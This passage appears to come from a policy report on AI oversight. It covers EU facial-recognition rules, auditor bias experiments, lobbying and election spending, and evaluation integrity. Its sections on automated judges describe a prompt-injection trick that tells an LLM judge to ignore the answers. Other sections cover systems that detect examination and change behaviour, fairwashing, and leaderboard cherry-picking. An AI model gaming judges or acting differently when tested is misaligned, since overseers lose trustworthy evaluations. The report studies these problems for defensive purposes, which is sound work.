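Police need a national law, in addition to the AI Act, to use the system. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, each country decides whether to allow any of the three exceptions.

**Legitimate aim.** The first exception covers searches for abducted children, other missing people, and victims of trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second covers imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks. The third covers suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, which excludes ordinary shoplifting.

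**Suitability.** If the cameras scan 500,000 faces and wrongly flag one in 10,000, they produce 50 false alerts and at most one correct alert. The system may still help, because checking 51 people is easier than checking 500,000. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

**Necessity.** A judge or an independent authority must find that the search is strictly necessary and limit its duration, area and targets. If recorded footage from one station would work about as well, the request should fail. In an urgent case, police may start before getting approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, police must stop at once and delete the data.

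In the balancing step, the authority compares the harm the child would suffer without the search with the search's consequences for everyone it affects. On Alexy's scale, the danger to the child is serious (4), but it is only plausible that the cameras will help (½), so the score is 2. If scanning half a million travellers is a moderate intrusion (2) that will certainly happen (1), the scores are equal. Restricting the search to one station for a few hours might make the intrusion light, and the search would then outweigh it by 2 to 1. The search would also outweigh the intrusion if police presented the cameras' usefulness as well established when it is only plausible, which would double their score to 4, so the test needs honest evidence about how well the system works.

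Simply comparing costs and benefits gives a clearer answer in this case, but a worrying one in another. Suppose the full search raises the child's chance of survival by five percentage points, a life is worth $10 million, each scan costs a traveller 10 cents' worth of privacy, and each false alert does $500 of harm. The benefit is $500,000 and the cost is $75,000, so the search passes. Now suppose a permanent network scans 500,000 faces a day and prevents 500 thefts of $200 each. The benefit is $100,000 a day and the cost is again $75,000, so the network passes too, although the AI Act would forbid police to use live identification for this purpose. At 20 cents per scan, the network would fail. Nobody knows the right price for the lost privacy, and the comparison leaves out people who avoid a demonstration because of the cameras unless somebody thinks to include them.

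However, an article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, called the exceptions vague and the safeguards insufficient. One exception covers a "foreseeable" terrorist attack, which a government could claim about almost any large city. The four-year threshold depends on national law, so a parliament could make more of the listed crimes qualify by raising their maximum sentences. The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded footage or private companies acting on their own behalf, which fall under other rules. The cameras may therefore already be in place when someone proposes using them live, which makes a ratchet more likely.

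### When the trade-off is real

Some trade-offs are real, not excuses. A complete ban on live identification could lead to a child's death, and supporters of a ban should accept that and explain why the ban is still justified. Their best reply is that exceptions tend to grow and that constant surveillance damages everyone else's freedom. This argument depends on how likely those harms are, so it needs evidence.

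Rights also conflict with each other. The abducted child has a right to safety, and the travellers have a right to privacy. Treating both as constraints doesn't settle which should take priority. End-to-end encryption, which prevents even the messaging company from reading a message, protects both dissidents and criminals from the police. Proportionality at least requires the decision-maker to state both losses and look for a measure that reduces one without greatly increasing the other.

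Arguments for AI safety can become arguments for surveillance. Abiri, for example, favours registers of computing power because they make it easier to monitor dangerous development. Anyone who makes such an argument should have to pass the same five steps as the police. A register of the few hundred largest customers of data centres might pass, since it would cover hardly any private individuals. A government archive of everything people ask chatbots probably would not, because companies could look for signs of weapons development without handing over everyone's questions about their health, marriage or politics.

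## Controlled experiments on auditors, tests and evaluators

In theory, auditors who depend on a company for work will go easy on it. This is hard to confirm from real audit reports, because a favourable report may simply mean that the company behaved well. Researchers can separate the two explanations with an experiment that assigns a new kind of audit to companies at random. Companies with and without the new audit are then alike on average, so any large difference that later appears between them probably comes from the audit. Regulators rarely allow such experiments. The best example so far involved factories in western India.

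### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a system of private audits because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each year, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. Auditors who cheated could lose their licence, and none could keep the same client for more than three years in a row, but these safeguards achieved little. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, although honest measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

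Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
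- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

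Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of those plants as meeting the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

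The table covers all the pollutants in the study.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Colleges' readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| False passes (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, which suggests that the new system did more than attract honest auditors.

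About six months after the last audit, emissions from plants in the new system were also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's focus on extreme violations. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

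The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false passes. It depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay may have helped, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once. They tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Two years may also be too short to tell whether factories would eventually bribe the people who repeat the readings.

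### What an AI regulator could copy

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on what the auditor measures. A public body could collect fees from AI developers and choose the third-party evaluator for each model, as some proposals for independent AI auditors suggest. Repeat tests could work better than they did in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a regulator that keeps an exact copy of a model can test it again a year later.

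The accuracy bonus is much harder to copy, because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Two laboratories that test the same water for the same pollutant follow a standard procedure and should get similar results, but evaluators who ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have to choose the questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the person who grades its answers. If one evaluator finds nothing and a second finds a serious danger, the first may have been lenient, or the second may have been more skilled. A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator would reward people for using the expected method and discourage them from looking for unexpected dangers. It would be safer to limit the bonus to narrow tasks, such as running a fixed set of questions and reporting the score honestly.

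There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new system than it needed, but an AI regulator might have only two or three qualified evaluators to choose from, all hoping to work with the same developers in future. Assigning them at random would do little to make them independent.

### Bias without bribery

Auditors can knowingly invent a reading, but they can also favour a client sincerely, in which case the threat of punishment may not help. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this sincere bias.

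The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The effect was modest, about 0.37 standard deviations, but it came from only a sentence about who the client was. The auditors were also unusually cautious. Many had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form told them that the study was about bias.

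The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures also favoured the client, but this result is doubtful. The paper gives a probability of 0.081 that chance would produce such a difference, while the test statistic beside it implies about 0.046, so one of the two must be wrong.

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public negotiated the sale of an invented company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Afterwards the advisers privately estimated the company's value. They received an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The $7.8 million gap is more than one standard deviation, a large effect. When asked how much their role had influenced them, the sellers' advisers admitted to a shift of only $0.9 million and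 the buyers' advisers to $0.1 million.

Some advisers earned a flat fee, some shared in their client's profit and some hoped for more work from the client. The type of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. However, there were only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The third experiment, with another 112 people and only flat fees, found the same kind of bias, with a gap of $5.2 million. Getting to know the client for a few minutes did not significantly increase the bias.

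Moore and colleagues conclude that fines are a poor remedy, because people can't correct a bias they don't notice. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this is too pessimistic, since most of the false passes disappeared after a new system changed both the auditors' incentives and their relationship with the plants. But false readings of a pollutant are easier to deter than generous interpretations of ambiguous cases, which are common in AI evaluation. Even an evaluator on a flat fee may lean towards the developer after weeks of working with its staff. Asking evaluators to form their own view before they see the developer's conclusion may not help, because Moore and colleagues tried something similar with the professional auditors and found no significant benefit.

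Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. The advisers exaggerated more when they had to reveal how they were paid, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. A direct replication of a later study by the same team again found that disclosure increased bias, although disclosure has reduced bias in some other settings. A rule that only requires evaluators to declare who pays them could therefore fail to reduce bias.

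### Tricking an automated judge

People who evaluate AI models increasingly use another model to mark the answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed how badly this could go wrong. They entered three popular chatbot tests with a fake model that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question.

Replies that praised themselves or begged for a good mark won less than 1% of comparisons. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions won 76.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for length. It told the judge to ignore the answers above and then presented a fake comparison between two blank answers. The judge tended to choose the first of two equal answers, and the fake comparison put the cheating reply in that position. Adding a string of nonsense found by trial and error raised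 the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The cheating replies could be written without seeing the test questions in advance.

Simple versions of the trick have since become less effective against some judges. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, gave a model marking criteria for school science questions and replaced the pupils' answers with fixed phrases, such as the single word "solution" or an order to mark the answer correct. The judge rejected more than 90% of these answers. The researchers did not try optimised nonsense like that of Zheng and colleagues, so this doesn't show that the original attack would fail. The judge was mediocre at marking honest answers. It agreed with the human marks 76% of the time when choosing between correct and incorrect, and 57% of the time with five categories.

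Training a judge to resist such tricks appears to help more than choosing a famous model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that an answer of only punctuation could fool GPT-4o, then a leading model, up to 35% of the time, while judges trained to resist such answers accepted almost none. But *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 10 judges and found that no family of models was robust against all the attacks. The wording of the judge's instructions also made a large difference.

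Judges can make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them, and repeated attempts make a false result more likely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises this problem for tests in which evaluators try to make a model produce something harmful. If the judge wrongly counts 5% of harmless replies as harmful, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts on a question has a 64% chance of recording at least one success even if every reply was harmless. The model then looks more dangerous than it is. A judge that misses harmful replies makes the opposite error, which a developer has less reason to report. A regulator can estimate both error rates by having people label a random sample of the replies, including some that the judge considered harmless.

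### Making a biased system look fair

A company can also mislead an auditor with a plausible explanation of how its system works. Aïvodji and colleagues called this "fairwashing" in a 2019 paper of that name. They took systems that treated groups unequally and searched for simple rules that reproduced most of each system's decisions but appeared fairer. They found such rules on standard datasets about income and reoffending, because many different sets of rules can describe a complicated system about equally well.

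For example, suppose software approves 60% of men's benefit claims and 40% of women's. An explanation that reverses one in ten decisions for each sex could show both approval rates as 50%. It would match the software 90% of the time and hide the 20-point gap. A regulator that accepts an explanation because it is 90% accurate should also check whether the remaining 10% of cases have something in common.

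A system can also behave differently while someone is examining it. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, explain a decision by changing details of a case and observing how the result changes. The altered cases often combine details in ways that no real person would. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a system that predicted reoffending from race alone for real people but switched to an irrelevant detail whenever a case looked artificial. LIME then attributed the predictions to the irrelevant detail instead of race. SHAP was harder to fool but could still be fooled. General-purpose models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, as Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues explain in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026).

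*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines when a regulator could detect that a company is giving it altered answers and everyone else the real ones. A regulator that tests the system on public data is easy to fool, because the company can prepare for it. A regulator with private data on the correct answers has a better chance of detecting the manipulation, because altering answers to make them look fair will often make some of them wrong.

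Suppose the regulator in the benefits example has 1,000 claims, and caseworkers have already established the right decision for each. The software is normally right 85% of the time, and the company changes 100 of its answers to close the gap between men and women. If the software was right about 70 of those 100 claims, its accuracy falls to 81%. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the regulator would notice the drop if it knew what accuracy to expect. But the company could choose claims where the software is right only half the time. Changing those answers leaves its accuracy at 85%, so the regulator sees nothing wrong. The regulator could check more reliably by comparing the answers it was given with decisions that real claimants received, but this requires access to the company's records or help from the claimants.

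### Instructions that change the result

Whoever commissions a test can influence the outcome without altering the model or the results. In *red-teaming*, testers try to make an AI system do something harmful. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others left the definition to the testers.

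To measure how much this matters, they then took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used with human testers, and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI model followed each version to write 100 attacks, and the researchers tried every attack on five models, one of which was a second copy of the attacker. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. After excluding failed runs, they had 20,812 results.

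| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Risk described broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some differences were larger for particular models. On the model GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for "physical harm" in general, but only 5.3% did when they named a specific danger, such as making the poison ricin, probably because the model's safeguards recognised the topic. A developer that wanted a reassuring number could ask testers to concentrate on the best-known dangers, which would look responsible.

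The evidence is stronger for some rows of the table than for others. Feffer and colleagues varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so they can attribute those differences to the instructions. They did not vary examples and definitions separately. Each of the five original sets either had them or didn't, so the apparent effect of examples could come from something else in those sets. The main patterns appeared again when they used a more advanced model as the attacker and as the target. But all the testers were AI models, and experienced human testers might ignore poor instructions or react to them differently.

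A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the instructions used, and Feffer and colleagues warn against comparing exercises that used different instructions. Regulators could require developers to publish the instructions, or to describe them if the full text would help criminals. Regulators could also write the instructions themselves, but one that wanted a model to look dangerous could then choose instructions to produce that result, just as a developer could to make it look safe.

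### Running an experiment inside an AI regulator

The Gujarat study comes closest to the conditions of a real AI regulator, since it used working auditors, real factories and an agency that could close those factories. But the agency wanted the experiment. 3ie, which helped fund the research, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator approved the changes and had members on the study team. An agency already captured by industry would be unlikely to agree to such an experiment.

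A national AI regulator could run a similar trial, but it would struggle to find enough companies. If it ran ten audits under each system, and false passes were as common as in Gujarat, it could expect about three false passes under the old system and none or one under the new. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. The regulator would get clearer results by randomising parts of each audit. For instance, it could give evaluators of the same model different instructions and compare their findings over hundreds of attempts. This would show how much the instructions matter, but not whether evaluators are more lenient when the developer pays them. To test that, the regulator would have to pay some evaluators itself and let the developer pay others to test the same model.

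## Records of influence: money, jobs, public comments and standards committees

Researchers cannot repeat the Gujarat experiment in politics, because they cannot assign donors to politicians at random. To study influence on lawmakers, they mostly use documents that companies and campaign groups must file. American law requires lobbyists and political committees to report their lobbying and campaign money, and most federal agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. These records show who tried to influence policy and how much they spent, but rarely whether it worked.

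### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. In the first quarter of 2026, those three companies together with Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress.

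OpenAI and Anthropic spend less on lobbying than the older companies, but their spending is growing. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported $1.02 million and Anthropic $1.56 million, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. In the third quarter, OpenAI spent $1.53 million and Anthropic $2.11 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter.

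The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog, put third-quarter lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. But the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two used the one in the lobbying act. This makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the same three filings gave two totals. The growth rate is safer to use than either total, if POGO counted both years the same way.

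The filings list topics but not what the company asked for. In the third quarter, for example, OpenAI discussed antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could help companies warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models or help them avoid competing, and the filing would look the same in either case.

Spending also tends to rise when a government starts to scrutinize an industry. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the third-quarter increase to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of regulation. In June the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, and rules on releasing new models then became one of the main subjects of lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Because the threat of rules may have caused the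 lobbying, a year with a lot of lobbying and many new rules doesn't prove that lobbying fails.

### Money promised, raised and spent

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated this spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stricter safeguards.

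Estimates of Leading the Future's size vary widely, depending on what is included. The group announced early on that donors had committed $140 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. It told NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Federal filings for the same period showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the network had spent at least $54 million by the November election and had just over $20 million left. Treating the $140 million in commitments as spending would overstate the network's spending by a factor of about 2.6.

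Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026). The restriction matters less if the gift pays for work that other donors would otherwise have funded, because their money can then go to campaigns.

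Tallies of spending on Congress don't include the money companies put into state politics. WUWM reports that Meta funded super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google both backed another super PAC for California's legislative races.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms, though the groups had not spent all of it. The centre, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. But its total includes money from both OpenAI's president and Anthropic, whose political networks opposed each other. The total shows how much the industry cares about regulation, but not which way the money influenced policy.

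### The Bores race

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's count is slightly lower, with the two spending $21.3 million on Bores out of $50.7 million on all primaries. The $21.3 million is more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

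Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, who finished second to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and co-sponsored Bores' law, according to an article republished by the advocacy group Encode. Public First, which backed Bores, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

No one knows how Bores would have done without either campaign. WUWM reported just before the vote that the advertising seemed mainly to have made him better known in a crowded field. The attacks may have cost him a narrow victory, or the publicity may have helped an obscure candidate finish second.

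The result may have mattered more to other politicians than to New York. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money, told WUWM that these groups mainly want to send a message to candidates who are considering a position on AI. If legislators quietly dropped plans for a bill after watching the attacks on Bores, no filing would record it. The campaign also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit.

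### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won, with two races still uncalled, when NDTV Profit reported the results. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its spending was more effective. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 50% chance would expect 42 victories even if its money changed nothing.

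The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had used the same approach. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI groups mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge.

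The table lists some races in which AI groups took part. Most of the figures come from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and the rest come from Stan and NDTV Profit.

| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
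| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, then $612,000 against her from a group that wants stricter rules | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Florida, governor | More than $2 million for Byron Donalds (Republican) | Donalds won |

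Every Republican candidate for Congress in the table lost, whether the money supported or opposed them. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. A Democrat might have won the Colorado seat without Public First's spending, so that result doesn't show that the spending worked. Several of the Republicans Public First backed lost, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports.

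South Carolina is the most interesting defeat, because Donald Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The industry's support may have become a liability there, but one race in an unusual year isn't enough to show that it did.

Winning candidates did not always do what their supporters wanted. Donalds supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

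### Why votes can match donations without influence

Donors prefer politicians who already agree with them, so a correlation between donations and votes is weak evidence of influence. Suppose that 50 of 100 legislators oppose a testing rule and 50 support it. An industry group gives money to 40 of the opponents and five of the supporters, and the money changes nobody's vote. The legislators who received money still vote against the rule far more often than the others (89% compared with 18%).

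The same problem affects comparisons between spending and national policy. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among the technology companies that spend most on lobbying. All three opposed state regulation of AI, and in December 2025 the president signed an order to limit it. They may have persuaded the White House, or it may have agreed with them from the start. It would be more informative to compare what the same politicians said and did before and after the money arrived.

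The November results don't show that the money was wasted, either. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so opponents of AI regulation can block a bill with 41. They can do this without electing a friendly majority or changing anyone's principles, as long as they have enough access to persuade a few senators that the bill should wait. A bill that never reaches a vote leaves little evidence of who stopped it, and Congress often fails to pass bills even when lobbyists don't oppose them.

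### Former officials

Companies can also gain access by hiring people who have it. American lobbyists must disclose senior government jobs they held in the previous 20 years, but a former official who advises a company without lobbying doesn't have to register. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* mentions that OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy. Someone in that kind of job could be very useful to the company without appearing in the lobbying records.

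In 2019, before the AI boom, the advocacy group Public Citizen studied the revolving door at the US Federal Trade Commission. It examined 41 top officials who had served there over two decades and found that 31 had worked for corporate interests on matters before the commission, either before joining it or after leaving. The commission has since demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy, according to Infobae. Public Citizen's count doesn't show that any of the 31 officials treated a company leniently. Most experienced competition lawyers have worked for companies, so a commission that hired none of them would have trouble finding staff.

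*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, comes closer to measuring an effect. Lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so the drop is good evidence that clients had been paying partly for access to the senator. It does not show that those clients got better laws in return.

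### What companies tell regulators in public

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that people cite in these comments. It covers 40 federal dockets (files on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten agencies. All 40 were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text.

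A language model then extracted the citations. To check its output, the researchers marked up 101 documents by hand. The model found 90% of the citation-containing sentences they had marked, and 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. Simple rules sorted most of the sources by type, and a second model searched the web for those the rules couldn't classify. The researchers checked 623 of the second model's confident answers and found three mistakes. They counted 26,540 citations in total, 54% of them to websites.

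The table compares each group with businesses that wrote comments of the same length. A value of 2 means twice as many citations.

| Commenters | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

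*No statistically significant difference from businesses.

Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Of 779 commenters in this part of the study, 56% cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Tran and colleagues write at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their data contradict this. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. The researchers present that last comparison as exploratory.

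Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through public comments alone. Companies' comments contain less technical evidence than other people's, but they should contain more if companies were trying to overwhelm agencies with it.

This is a weaker test of Wagner's theory than it appears, because the theory is about the total amount of material and the comparison adjusts for length. Suppose a university sends ten pages with 24 citations and a company sends 100 pages with 100 citations. The university cites 2.4 times as much per page, but an official has about four times as many of the company's sources to check. The study also excluded attachments such as reports and research papers, which are a natural place for a company to put its technical studies. Businesses submitted the most comments of any group (709), and the trade associations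 that often speak for them cited law heavily. The study is still evidence against the simpler idea that companies' comments cite an unusual amount of research.

A citation count also misses uncited evidence, such as a company's unpublished test results, which might influence a regulator more than 20 published papers. The study did not examine whether each citation supported a claim, criticised it or had little to do with it. It also couldn't measure what regulators did with the evidence, because many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule. Tran and colleagues mention a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cite a comment to explain why they rejected it, partly to protect themselves in court.

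### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Much of the technical detail of the EU AI Act comes from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Unlike American public comments, its working drafts are not freely available. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of 143 committee members came from companies or consultancies.

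This figure is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove capture. Some consultants work for public bodies as well as industry, and companies don't all want the same standard. A business that buys AI software to screen job applicants may want stricter tests than the business that sells it. Engineers who will apply a standard also know which tests are practical. The members don't have the final say, because national standards bodies vote on the text and the European Commission decides whether complying with it will count as complying with the Act.

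A headcount can also understate industry's influence. Drafting a standard takes years, and the members' employers usually pay for it. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and write the first draft, while a small charity may only be able to attend two meetings a year. The EU funds some organisations to represent consumers and workers in standards bodies, but those organisations cannot vote on the final text.

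National standards bodies already submit written comments on drafts. Publishing these comments with the drafts and the committee's replies would cost little and would let outsiders see who proposed each change.

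## Records of what companies report to overseers

Companies supply much of the evidence that overseers use to judge them, including test scores, audits and risk assessments. Researchers can sometimes compare this evidence with what the company knew or what outsiders later found. When the two differ, the company may have meant to deceive, had a good reason for secrecy, made an honest mistake, or ignored a reporting rule that nobody enforced. Deceit is the hardest of these to prove because it requires evidence of intent.

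### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by blind comparison. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one. The votes give each model a score, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

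Luck explains part of the simulated 100-point gain, but not most of it. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies finished 17 points apart, so a company could gain a little just by entering the same model twice. This is the cherry-picking strategy from Burnat and Davidson's simulation. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten versions should beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, so a 100-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. After 3,000 votes, chance usually moves a score by less than 10 points. Most of the gain would therefore come from picking a version that users preferred, which is also how a company would normally develop a product.

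LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that in March 2024 it had published its policy on testing models before release. It rejected a proposal to publish the scores of unreleased versions, because nobody else could test them. It was more receptive to the complaint that some models appeared in far more comparisons than others, and said it would design a new way of choosing which models to compare.

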